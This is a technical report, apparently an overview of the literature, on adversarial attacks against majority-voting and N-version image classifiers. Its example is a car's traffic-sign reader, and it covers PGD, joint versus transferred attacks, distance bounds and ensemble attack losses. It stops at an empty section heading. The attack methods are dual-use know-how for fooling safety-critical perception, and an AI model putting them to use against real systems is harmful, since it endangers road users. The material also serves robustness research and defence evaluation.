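# Joint adversarial attacks on majority-voting and N-version perception

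## Redundant classifiers, voters and the two ways to attack them

A redundant perception system gives the same scene to several classifiers and combines their answers into one. Each classifier is called a member, the component that combines the answers is the voter, and the members and the voter's rule together make up an ensemble. For example, a car might read speed-limit signs with three neural networks and act on whatever at least two of them report. If one network misreads a sign, the car still uses the correct limit as long as the other two read it correctly.

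To make the car misread the sign, an attacker has to get at least two of the three networks to misread it. The attacker can alter the sign until one network misreads it and hope that the same alteration works on a second, or can design the alteration against all three networks and the voter together. How much harder the vote makes the attack depends on which of these the attacker is able to do and on how likely the networks are to make mistakes together. Engineers were debating the problem of shared mistakes long before cars used neural networks.

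### From N-version programming to N-version perception

The arrangement comes from N-version programming, a software technique that Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis introduced in 1977. Separate teams write N programs from one specification without consulting each other. All N programs run on the same input, and a voter passes on the answer that most of them give. Running N copies of a single program would protect against a broken processor but not against a bug, because every copy would have it. The hope was that separate teams would make different mistakes.

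In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The versions then ran on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and the worst got 99% of the cases right. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures had occurred independently at the measured rates. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Of two versions with that fault, the less reliable one failed in every case where the fault made the other fail. Knight and Leveson concluded that reliability estimates based on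 independence may be too optimistic, but not that N-version programming is useless.

Machida extended the idea to trained models in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019). A trained model comes from examples instead of a specification, so its errors come mainly from the learning algorithm and the training data, and a slightly different picture of the same object can change its answer. Because of that sensitivity, N-version machine learning can use one model on different pictures, say from two cameras, as well as different models, or combine the two. Machida likens three models with a majority vote to triple modular redundancy, the hardware scheme in which three units vote, but assumes that the models share some of their errors.

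On ordinary inputs, the classifiers can share few errors. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* describes three quite different classifiers; all three failed together on only 2 of 980 images of a handwritten zero. Reliability studies have since measured shared errors on harder tasks. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) applies the approach to object detection, where the voter must merge boxes as well as labels.

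### What the voter does with three answers

The example from here on is a car that reads traffic signs with three image classifiers of different design, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined these networks into one sign reader in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*. The attacker wants the car to read a 20 speed limit sign as 70, a confusion that Gao and colleagues found to be frequent even without an attacker.

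Under hard voting, each network casts one vote for a class. In the majority version, a class needs more than half of the votes to win, and the voter gives no output if no class gets them. Under soft voting, the voter adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each class and picks the class with the highest total. The two rules can disagree. Suppose AlexNet and VGG16 each give 55% to "20" and 45% to "70", while EfficientNet-B0 gives 1% to "20" and 99% to "70". Hard voting picks "20" by 2 votes to 1, while soft voting picks "70" by 1.89 to 1.11. One badly fooled network can therefore decide a soft vote if the others are nearly evenly split between the two classes, so counting fooled networks makes sense only for hard voting.

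With hard votes, the designer also sets an agreement threshold, the number of members that must name the same class before the voter answers. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) calls it the agreement number and separates agreement from correctness, which earlier models of voting had treated as the same thing. A voter can check only whether answers match. The table shows the consequences for an attacker, assuming all three networks read the unaltered sign correctly and there are more than two classes.

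| Rule | To force a wrong output | To force no output |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (2 of 3) | Fool two members, both into the same wrong class | Fool two members, into different wrong classes |
| Unanimity (3 of 3) | Fool all three, into the same wrong class | Fool one member, into any wrong class |

Requiring unanimity makes it as hard as possible for an attacker to force a wrong output, but very easy to force no output. Whether a missing output matters depends on what the machine does next. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, which runs two programs side by side. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects, and backup procedures still allow a safe landing. In a Swedish railway system with two programs, disagreement turned the signals red. A car in moving traffic that gets no reading from a sign has no such obvious safe state.

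The table changes if there are only two classes or if the voter cannot abstain. With two classes ("stop sign" or "no stop sign"), all wrong votes agree, so the attacker doesn't have to make them match. McAllister and colleagues propose a voter that always answers. It picks the most common answer and, in a tie, chooses at random among the tied answers. If an attack makes the three networks output 70, 50 and 20, and one of these is correct, that voter will be wrong two times in three.

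A high threshold also makes the voter abstain more often when there is no attack. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2019) describe *n-ML*, a defence in which the voter abstains below a set level of agreement. They calculate that five independent members, each right 95% of the time, would all be right at once only 77% of the time.

### The calculation that voting is meant to earn

Suppose each of the three networks misreads 5% of signs, and suppose the errors are independent. A majority fails when exactly two networks are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

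3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

That is 0.725%, about a seventh of the error rate of one network. It slightly overstates the danger, because it counts cases in which the wrong networks name different classes and the voter outputs nothing. But if the three networks always fail on the same signs, the majority fails on 5% of signs and the two extra networks provide no benefit.

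Real systems fall somewhere between. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) applies N-version voting to programs written by language models and measures "redundancy effectiveness", the actual gain from voting divided by the gain expected under independence. If the majority of our three networks were wrong on 3% of signs, voting would gain 2 of the 4.275 percentage points expected under independence, an effectiveness of about 47%.

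All of this concerns signs that turn up by chance. Under the usual rules of the attack literature, as described in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), the starting image is drawn at random from the data, but the attacker chooses how to change it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million random tests would miss a failure that occurs once in a billion random inputs more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker, however, deliberately searches for such inputs.

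### Adversarial examples and how to make one

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model go wrong. In the standard setting, the attacker starts from a normal image and may change it only up to a limit, the perturbation budget, usually written ε. A norm measures the size of the change. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

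These limits permit quite different attacks. A sign image of 48 by 48 pixels in three colours consists of 6,912 numbers between 0 and 1. A common L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every number change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, so the L2 distance can reach about 2.6. A small sticker changes few pixels, but some of them completely, so its L0 norm is low and its L∞ norm is close to 1. None of the norms matches what a person would notice. *Deep Latent Defence* (2019) mentions rotations and patches, which can have enormous norms and still not look like an attack to a viewer. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits fit real threats badly, but defend them because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

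The workhorse for finding such changes is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker needs a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on the true class, and the gradient of that loss, which shows how to nudge each pixel to raise it. Under an L∞ budget one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

where xₜ is the current image, y the true class, α the step size and Π the operation that pulls the image back inside the budget if the step has left it. PGD starts at a random point within the budget and, according to Sharif and colleagues, typically takes 20 to 100 steps.

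This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. That is often not enough against a voter, because the change may push the networks to different wrong classes, such as 70 for one and 50 for another. A targeted attack picks the wrong class in advance and lowers the loss for that class. To test their own ensemble fairly, Sharif and colleagues ran a targeted attack for every possible wrong class and counted a success if any of them got past the agreement threshold.

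The attacker also needs some access to the networks. A white-box attacker knows all the parameters and can compute exact gradients. A grey-box attacker knows the design but not the parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither, though some can send inputs to the system and see the outputs. These definitions vary between papers. Sharif and colleagues' black-box attacker does not even know that a defence exists and sends no queries. According to *Deep Latent Defence*, "grey box" most commonly means that the attacker does not know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except a small secret that is easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers.

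The three labels do not fit well when an attacker knows everything about one member of an ensemble, perhaps because the manufacturer took it from a public repository, and nothing about the other two.

### The transferred attack and the joint attack

That half-informed attacker will probably try a transferred attack. For the 20 sign, the attacker runs targeted PGD against AlexNet alone until AlexNet classifies the sign as 70, then shows the altered sign to the whole system. The attack succeeds if VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0 also classifies it as 70, and fails if both still classify it as 20, since the majority is then 2–1 for the right answer. It works surprisingly often because networks that do the same job tend to have similar gradients, so a change that hurts one is likely to hurt another. The attacker can also use one or more home-made substitute networks instead of a member, and the attack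 still counts as transferred as long as the search never uses the members that will decide the vote.

A joint attack searches using all the members that matter to the vote, along with the voter's rule. The simplest form adds up the three networks' losses for the class 70 and uses PGD to minimize the sum, so each step is a compromise between three gradients. The voter's rule determines when the attack has succeeded. Majority voting requires only two networks to output 70, so the attacker can target the easiest of the three possible pairs, while unanimity requires all three.

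Both attacks look for an image within the budget that at least two networks classify as 70. Whether such an image exists doesn't depend on how the attacker searches for it. The transferred attack uses one network's gradient and fools a second network only by chance, so its failure is weak evidence that no such image exists. A defence that has faced only transferred attacks has therefore not been tested much.

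### Four measures of attacker effort

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) describes what an attacker can do in terms of knowledge, limits on the perturbation, and computation. For a redundant system, it is useful to count queries separately as a fourth measure. Knowledge is what the attacker has to know about each member and the voter. Perturbation size is the size of the change to the input, measured in a stated norm. Computation is the work done on the attacker's own machines, and queries are the inputs sent to the live system.

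In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use "query" for every forward or backward pass through a model, which is computation in the sense above. An attack that uses thousands of such queries may never have been run against a working system.

The sign reader shows why a single measure of effort is misleading. Forty PGD steps against AlexNet take 80 passes, half forward and half backward. A joint attack on the three networks takes 240, so by this measure redundancy triples the attacker's work. If the attacker would settle for any misreading and tries all 42 wrong classes in the German traffic-sign benchmark, the total is 10,080 passes. But Sharif and colleagues timed a single traffic-sign network at 0.68 milliseconds for a batch of 32 images, so for networks of that size ten thousand passes take seconds, or perhaps a minute allowing for slower backward passes. The attack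 still requires no queries to the car. The main difficulty may be getting the parameters of the second and third networks, which the pass count doesn't measure.

The ranking of defences can also change with perturbation size alone. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack, at a single perturbation budget ε. Scionis and colleagues measured it across budgets from small to large. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under the L2 norm as the budget varied. An ensemble may beat a single network at ε = 8/255 but lose to it at 16/255.

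## How far one input must move to fool a majority

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for every pixel value. A classifier assigns each point a class, and its decision boundaries are the surfaces where the class changes. The attacker starts at the picture of the 20 sign and looks for a point that AlexNet classifies as 70. The distance to the nearest such point is AlexNet's margin, and the perturbation budget must be at least as large as the margin. To fool a majority of three networks, the attacker has to cross more than one network's boundary with the same move, so the distance also depends on how those boundaries lie relative to each other.

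### The regions that several classifiers create

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) divides this space into regions according to the answers that all the classifiers give. Each region has one combination of answers, such as 20 from AlexNet, 70 from VGG16 and 20 from EfficientNet-B0. With n classifiers and k classes, there are at most kⁿ regions. There can be far fewer. For example, three identical copies of one network always agree, so there are only k regions.

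Three networks that each choose among the 43 classes of the German traffic-sign benchmark can produce at most 43³ = 79,507 combinations of outputs. In 127 of these, a majority of the networks output the 70 km/h sign. All three do so in one combination, and exactly two do so in the other 3 × 42 = 126.

Perdomo and Singer call a region a feasible misclassification set if the attacker can reach it within the budget and every classifier is wrong there. Reaching such a region does not guarantee a wrong output from a majority voter: of the 74,088 combinations in which all three networks are wrong, 68,880 contain three different wrong answers. (These are counts of combinations. They give no idea of how large or how near the regions are.)

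### The distance to a joint mistake

The distance is easy to calculate for linear classifiers, which score each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values and pick the highest score. The boundary between 20 and 70 is then flat, and the shortest way across it runs along its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Suppose that every member has the same margin d, and that any two normals have the same cosine c. A cosine of 1 means that the normals point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and a negative value that they partly oppose each other. The shortest move, in the L2 norm, that makes m members answer 70 at once has length

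d · √( m / (1 + (m − 1)c) )

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that this formula is a lower bound for m classifiers with gradients of equal length at equal angles. Let s be the sum of the m unit normals. To cross a boundary, a move r needs a component of at least d along that boundary's normal. Adding the m requirements gives r · s ≥ md, so the length of r is at least md/|s|, which equals the formula because |s| = √(m(1 + (m − 1)c)). A move along s reaches the bound because s makes the same angle with every normal, so the move crosses all the boundaries at once.

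In the same picture, a transferred attack by someone who knows only AlexNet moves the input along AlexNet's normal and crosses the other members' boundaries after a distance of d/c, if c is positive. The figures in the table are this report's own calculations for three members, not measurements.

| Cosine c | Transferred attack, along one normal | Joint attack on two of three | Joint attack on all three |
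|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00d | 1.00d | 1.00d |
| 0.365 (illustrative) | 2.74d | 1.21d | 1.32d |
| 0 | never succeeds | 1.41d | 1.73d |
| −0.5 | never succeeds | 2.00d | impossible |

When the cosine between the members' normals is 0.365, a joint attacker must move the input 21% further to fool a majority than to fool a single member. A tester who tried only the transferred attack would measure the increase as 174%. If the normals were perpendicular, the tester would find no successful attack, although a joint attacker would need to move the input only 41% further than for a single member.

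Adding members increases the distance an input must move only slowly. If all normals are perpendicular, fooling a majority of n members requires moving the input √((n + 1)/2) times the single margin d, so doubling the distance takes seven members and a tenfold increase takes 199. If the cosine c between normals is positive, the distance never exceeds d/√c, however many members the designer adds. For c = 0.365, that limit is 1.66d.

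Dabouei and colleagues point out that the distance an input must move to fool all m members goes to infinity as the cosine between their normals approaches −1/(m − 1), and they train members towards that value. Fooling a majority of three members takes only two of them, which limits how much opposed normals can help. The average cosine between three directions cannot be below −0.5, so at least one pair has a cosine of −0.5 or higher. If the members are linear and have equal margins d, an attacker can fool that pair by moving the input at most 2d, whatever the directions. Requiring unanimity can make a wrong output impossible, but fooling one member is then enough to stop the system from giving any output.

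Unequal margins help the attacker, who will target the members with the smallest margins. If the margins are d, d and 3d and the normals are perpendicular, moving the input by 1.41d still fools the majority, so the third member's larger margin adds no protection.

The distance an input must move to fool several models at once depends on the angles between their decision boundaries as well as on the margins, but two papers infer it from the margins alone. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a detector that combines votes from several layers of a language model, and sets its robustness radius to exactly the Γ-th smallest margin, where Γ is the number of layers an attacker must flip. This radius is a safe minimum, since no smaller move can flip Γ layers, but the true distance can be larger. If an attacker must cross two perpendicular boundaries, each at distance 1, the Γ-th smallest margin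 is 1 and the true distance is 1.41. Perdomo and Singer also ignore the angles when they write that a budget above the largest margin guarantees a region where all linear classifiers fail. In the same example, a budget of 1.2 exceeds both margins but is too small to cross both boundaries.

### The norm decides what redundancy costs

All these distances are L2 distances, and other norms can give quite different answers. Suppose AlexNet used only the left half of the sign and VGG16 only the right half. A perturbation that fools both is then two perturbations side by side. Its L0 size is the sum of their L0 sizes, because the attacker has to alter both sets of pixels. Its L2 size is the square root of the sum of their squared L2 sizes. Its L∞ size is only the larger of their L∞ sizes, because changing the right half doesn't affect the largest change on the left. If an L∞ limit of 8/255 is enough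 to fool each network alone, it is enough to fool both.

Members that read separate pixels have perpendicular normals, but so can members that read the same pixels. For example, two linear members might give every pixel equal weight, agree on half of the pixels about whether brightening favours 70, and disagree on the other half. Under an L∞ budget, the disagreeing half doesn't help the attacker, because any change there that moves one member towards 70 moves the other away. The attacker has to use only the agreeing half and change each of its pixels twice as much as when fooling one member. Under an L0 budget, the attacker picks pixels from the agreeing half and needs no more of them than for one member, as long as that half has enough. The next table, also calculated for this report, gives the budget needed to fool both members as a multiple of the budget needed to fool one.

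| Two members with equal costs | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate pixels | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Same pixels, agreeing on half of them | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

The cosine is zero in both of the lower rows, and the L0 and L∞ columns are reversed. An appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a related construction for larger groups, with k mutually perpendicular patterns of plus and minus ones that each match a given sign pattern at only 1/√k of full strength. A uniform change would therefore need to be √k times as large to work on k members with such patterns.

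Whether a vote raises the required perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. A defence that forces its members to use different parts of the sign makes a small sticker harder to place but does not protect against faint noise across the whole image. Machida's two-camera arrangement is the clearest case of members using separate pixels, at least for an attacker who can edit both image files. An attacker who alters the sign itself changes both images together.

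### Finding the input

A short distance helps the attacker little if the right point is very hard to find. For linear classifiers, Perdomo and Singer show that every region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Finding the nearest point of a region is then a quadratic program, which minimises the squared length of the move subject to n(k − 1) linear inequalities that make each classifier give the desired answer. The three sign networks would require 126 inequalities if they were linear. Standard solvers handle such programs in polynomial time. The attacker solves one program for each useful region and keeps the shortest move.

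With a fixed number of classifiers, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of classes, so the search takes polynomial time. If the number of classifiers grows with the size of the problem, the number of regions grows exponentially. Fifty classifiers with two classes each already allow about 10¹⁵ combinations of outputs.

Perdomo and Singer prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. The proof uses one classifier per number to encode the subset-sum problem, which is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a target B. Classifier i depends only on coordinate i, and the defender selects it with a probability equal to the i-th number. The starting point lies on every classifier's decision boundary, so the attacker can fool any subset of classifiers with a tiny move. Making the defender err with probability exactly B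 then requires finding a subset of the numbers that adds up to B.

But no attacker wants an error rate of exactly B. In the constructed example, an attacker who wants as many errors as possible can raise every coordinate and fool every member. Fooling as many members as possible is also hard in the worst case, though, because it includes the problem of finding the half of a sphere that contains the most points from a given set. Both problems are hard only when there are many members, so a car with three or five networks gets no protection from this hardness.

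Even with many members, the search is easy whenever a region that fools all of them lies within the budget. For two-class linear members, Perdomo and Singer use a loss that measures how far the image still is on the correct side of a member's boundary and is zero once the member is wrong. The weighted sum of these losses is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum. PGD comes within δ of the lowest possible value after a number of steps on the order of ε²/δ². For a budget of 2 and a tolerance of 0.1 that is around 400 steps, and the number of members does not enter, although each step needs a gradient from every one of them. If some point fools everyone, the lowest value is zero, and PGD gets arbitrarily close to it. (Close to zero can still mean just short of a boundary, so in practice the attacker aims slightly past it.)

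The guarantee disappears if no point within the budget fools every member, and this case matters under majority voting. If three members have normals with a cosine of −0.5 between each pair, the normals cancel, so the gradient of the equally weighted sum is zero at the starting image and PGD started there does not move. Yet a perturbation of size 2d fools two of the members. An attacker who knows that two votes suffice can drop one member from the sum and easily find such an input.

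### When the attacker should randomise

Much of *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* concerns a defender who picks one classifier at random for each input instead of taking a vote. Suppose that three members have perpendicular normals and the budget is 1.5d, so the attacker can fool any two members but not all three. If the attacker always uses the same input, one member still reads the sign correctly, and a defender who found out which one could use it every time. The attacker can prevent this by preparing three inputs, one to fool each pair, and choosing among them at random. Each member is then wrong two times in three, so the defender gains nothing by preferring one.

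Perdomo and Singer treat this as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The defender chooses probabilities over the classifiers, the attacker chooses probabilities over the perturbations, and the payoff is the expected error rate. At the equilibrium neither side can do better by changing its own probabilities. An algorithm called multiplicative weights finds it approximately:

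1. Give every classifier the same weight.
2. Find the perturbation that causes the largest weighted error.
3. Reduce the weights of the classifiers that it fooled, so that the next perturbation concentrates on those that resisted.
4. Repeat, and at the end pick at random among all the perturbations found.

By their analysis, the result is within δ of the equilibrium after 4 ln n/δ² rounds, where n is the number of members. For three members and a δ of 0.1, that is about 440 rounds. They used 30 rounds in their experiments, which included trained networks.

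The attacker doesn't need to randomise against a fixed majority voter, because each of the three inputs produces two votes for 70 and so wins every time. Randomising also matters less than the game suggests if the attacker already knows the defender's probabilities, because at 1.5d one fixed input also succeeds two times in three against a defender who picks a member uniformly at random. If the budget shrinks to 1.2d, the attacker can fool only one member at a time, so a defender who picks at random is wrong one time in three and the majority voter is never wrong. For a given image and an attacker who knows the members, voting thus gives complete protection up to a certain distance and none beyond it, while picking at random spreads the risk more evenly.

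### Where trained networks depart from the flat picture

The formula requires flat boundaries and equal margins, which trained networks don't have. A network is roughly linear very close to an image, but the boundary may lie beyond the range where that approximation holds. The regions are then no longer convex, and Perdomo and Singer give no guarantee for this case.

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports low average cosines of 0.185 among the networks used to build an attack and 0.024 between those networks and the ones under attack. With these values, the formula for two members gives 1.30d and 1.40d, close to the perpendicular case. If the normals were perpendicular, a transferred attack should practically never work, because moving along one normal makes almost no progress along the other.

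Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that the gradients of five networks trained on the ImageNet photographs were nearly perpendicular. They made untargeted adversarial images against one network with a large change, typically about 23 of 255 brightness levels. The other four still classified only 5% to 39% of these images correctly, depending on which network was attacked and which was tested. Liu and colleagues also mapped the decision boundaries and found that those of different networks lie close together. The gradient at the starting image is evidently a poor predictor of where the boundary lies farther from that image.

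*FlyHack* (2026) reports a similar finding for models of the fly's visual system and small convolutional networks. The mean cosine was 0.14 among the fly models and −0.08 among convolutional networks of the same size. At a fixed perturbation limit, attacks still transferred in 61% of cases among the fly models and 50% among the convolutional networks. When each perturbation was scaled to the smallest size that fooled its own source model, the rates dropped to 15% and 29%, respectively. The convolutional figures come from only six ordered pairs of networks per condition, so the difference between the two families means little.

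*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distance between the boundaries of neural networks that classify handwritten digits. Along the direction of an attack on one network, that network's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the L2 norm, and a second network's boundary differed from it by 0.32. A transferred attack therefore needed roughly 20% more distance than an attack on the first network alone. For flat boundaries with equal margins, that would correspond to a cosine of about 0.84. When the second network had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training), the gap grew to 0.63, or 38%. A joint attack can use a better direction, so it would need no more distance than a transferred attack.

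The perturbations that fool both of two models can also span many dimensions. For two simple networks, Tramèr and colleagues found on average 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations that fooled the first, of which 25 also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, the numbers were only 15 and 2. They also built a variant of the digit data on which attacks do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, so transfer is common but not guaranteed.

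The cosine alone is a poor guide, partly because it ignores curvature. *TRS* (2021) derives a lower bound on how often attacks transfer that depends on both the similarity of the gradients and a term ½βε², where β limits how fast the gradient can change and ε is the budget. This term bounds how far the loss can differ from its straight-line approximation, and it quadruples when the budget doubles. Making the gradients perpendicular therefore solves only part of the problem if the loss remains strongly curved.

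### What ensemble diversity means under attack

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a robustness bound for models that fit the data about equally well. If their failures on an attacked input are independent, the probability that a majority fails falls exponentially with the number of models, and a similar bound holds for weak correlation. Designers often hope that varied members will fail independently even under attack, and this is plausible for an input made against one outside model. The theorem does not apply to a joint attack, because the attacker chooses the input so that the members fail together.

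Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, ask what diversity consists of for an ensemble that averages its members' outputs. They use the squared loss, the squared difference between output and correct value, and treat each member as linear near the image. The loss under the worst perturbation within the budget then breaks up exactly:

ensemble loss = average member loss − prediction diversity − gradient diversity − cross diversity

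Prediction diversity is the spread of the members' outputs on the unaltered image. Gradient diversity is ε² times the difference between the average squared gradient length and the squared length of the average gradient. Cross diversity uses the product of a model's gradient length and its error. It is 2ε times the difference between the members' average product and the averaged model's product. Prediction diversity therefore matters most when the attack budget ε is small, and gradient diversity matters most when it is large.

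Suppose two members both have an error of 0.2 and perpendicular gradients of length 1, and the budget is 0.5. An attack on either member alone raises its loss to (0.2 + 0.5)² = 0.49. An attack on the average of the two raises its loss to only 0.306, because the average has a gradient of length 0.71. Gradient diversity accounts for 0.125 of the difference and cross diversity for 0.059. Prediction diversity is zero because both members give the same output.

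Many earlier defences tried to lower the average cosine between gradients, but the decomposition shows why this may not lower the ensemble loss. Guo and colleagues construct two pairs of linear models with the same cosine and the same average member loss, but with ensemble losses of 8 and about 7.2. The pairs differ in gradient length. In a test with up to twelve convolutional networks, the ensemble loss kept falling as they added members, while the average cosine hardly changed.

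They also prove that calculating diversity exactly is NP-hard for just two networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The difficulty has little to do with redundancy, since their proof starts by showing that finding the worst-case loss of a single such network is NP-hard. Because the decomposition describes averaged outputs, it is informative about soft voting but much less so about hard voting, where the size of a member's error doesn't matter once its answer has changed.

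In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) prove that, under assumptions about curvature and accuracy, combining two networks by average or maximum lowers the expected error on pairs of similar images from different classes. Their theorem has the same limit, because it doesn't cover hard votes or show how far an attacker would have to move an input. Diversity can also help an attacker who builds the attack on a set of substitute models. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse such attacks in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They recommend using more substitutes and making them more diverse, and support this with experiments on 54 models.

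Dabouei and colleagues come closest to testing the distance formula on trained networks. They trained members to have opposed gradients of equal length, then used the DeepFool attack to estimate the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the ensemble's averaged answer. With four members, this perturbation was 2.4 to 2.75 times as large as the one needed to fool the most robust member, depending on the dataset. Without the part of the training that equalises gradient lengths, the gain was much smaller, and attacks on ensembles of three succeeded while fooling only 37% of the members on average. A hard majority vote would have resisted those inputs. The ratios depend on how well DeepFool finds the nearest mistake, and a stronger attack could make them smaller.

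## Algorithms that attack the members and the voter together

DeepFool could attack the ensembles of Dabouei and colleagues because those ensembles average their members' outputs, and an average has a gradient. A hard vote has no gradient that an attacker can use. Suppose AlexNet gives 60% to "20" and 40% to "70". A small change to the sign may move these figures to 59% and 41%, but AlexNet still votes for 20. Its vote changes only when 70 overtakes 20. Even then, the system's output may not change, since it is the same at 3–0 as at 2–1. The gradient of the output is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the output changes, so a PGD step based on it leaves the image unchanged.

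An attacker who has the members' parameters can use gradients even though the vote itself doesn't change smoothly. The scores each network computes before voting do change smoothly, so the attacker can replace the vote with a smooth function of those scores, follow that function's gradient and check the real vote after every step. The algorithms differ mainly in the function they use. If the function is poorly chosen, the attack fails on images where a better one would have succeeded, and the ensemble looks more robust than it is.

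### Summing the logits

A logit is the raw score that a network gives a class before converting its scores to probabilities. In the simplest substitute, the attacker adds up the three networks' logits for each class and runs PGD on the totals as if they came from one network. Each step needs one gradient from every member, so three for the sign reader. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that this was the only published way to attack a voted ensemble at the time.

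When logits are summed, one badly fooled network can outweigh the other two even more easily than in a soft vote, because a logit has no upper limit. If AlexNet's logit for "70" is 5 points higher than its logit for "20", while VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 each favour "20" by 2, the sum favours "70" by 1 but the majority vote is still 2–1 for "20". More attack steps don't necessarily help, because raising AlexNet's margin from 5 to 6 improves the sum exactly as much as lowering VGG16's from 2 to 1, even though the attacker already has AlexNet's vote.

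### Summing the losses

The attacker can instead add up the members' losses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes several versions of this method from a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Entrants wrote programs to fool classifiers they could not see, and the three best teams in the targeted track all built their images against sets of known networks. Their formulas work just as well when the known networks are the members themselves.

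FatFingers, the team in third place, compared two losses. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the three networks give to "70", these are

J_prob = −log[(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3]

J_loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃)/3

J_prob is the loss of a soft vote, and J_loss is the average of the three networks' individual losses. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so J_prob ≤ J_loss. An attacker who reduces J_loss therefore also lowers an upper bound on J_prob. J_loss is easier to minimise because each network has its own term. In J_prob, all three networks share one logarithm, so the gradient for each depends on the outputs of the others.

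Suppose AlexNet assigns "70" a probability of 90%, VGG16 9% and EfficientNet-B0 1%. The size of the gradient with respect to a network's logit for "70" is proportional to p(1 − p) under J_prob and to 1 − p under J_loss. With J_prob, AlexNet accounts for about half of the total and EfficientNet-B0 for only 5%, so the attack puts the most weight on a network it has already fooled. With J_loss, AlexNet accounts for 5% and EfficientNet-B0 for about half.

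In the team's targeted attacks, summing the losses worked better than summing the probabilities for the same number of steps. But it may not be the best choice overall, since TSAIL, the team that won both attack tracks, averaged logits instead. TSAIL also added momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each step.

Against a majority voter, J_loss has the opposite fault. It puts the most effort into the member that is hardest to fool, although two wrong votes are enough. If no image within the budget can fool EfficientNet-B0, half of the pull in the example is wasted. Competitors saved some effort by leaving out members they had already fooled. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, noticed that undefended networks were typically fooled within three or four steps and that attacking them further had little benefit. FatFingers included or left out each network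 at every step, depending on its current loss.

Devvrit and colleagues get a similar effect from the Carlini–Wagner loss, which measures how far the true class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes and stops falling once the true class no longer leads. A fooled member then contributes no gradient, but it contributes again if a later step makes it correct. This loss is close to the one Perdomo and Singer use for linear members. All these sums require one gradient per active member at each step.

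### Attacking the weakest member that is still correct

Devvrit and colleagues also propose to attack only one member at a time:

1. Run the image through all the members and stop if the vote is wrong.
2. Among the members that are still correct, pick the one that gives the true class the lowest probability.
3. Take one attack step against that member alone, and pull the image back inside the budget if necessary.
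4. Repeat until the steps run out.

The step can come from PGD or any other white-box attack. Each step needs a forward pass through every member to find the weakest, and only one backward pass to compute the gradient. That is four passes with three members and ten with nine, compared with six and eighteen for a sum. An attacker who wants the specific output "70" can instead pick, among the networks that don't yet answer "70", the one that gives it the highest probability.

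This attack follows one gradient at a time, so it can't stall where the members' gradients cancel. PGD on the equally weighted sum gets stuck against three linear members with opposed normals. On the same members, this attack fools one, then alternates between that member and a second one until it reaches a point where both are wrong.

The rule is greedy, though, so the attack fools the weakest member first even if that member's gradient opposes those of the other two. It may then run out of budget before fooling a second member, even if a small change to the original image would make the other two give the same wrong answer.

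### Attacking every smallest majority

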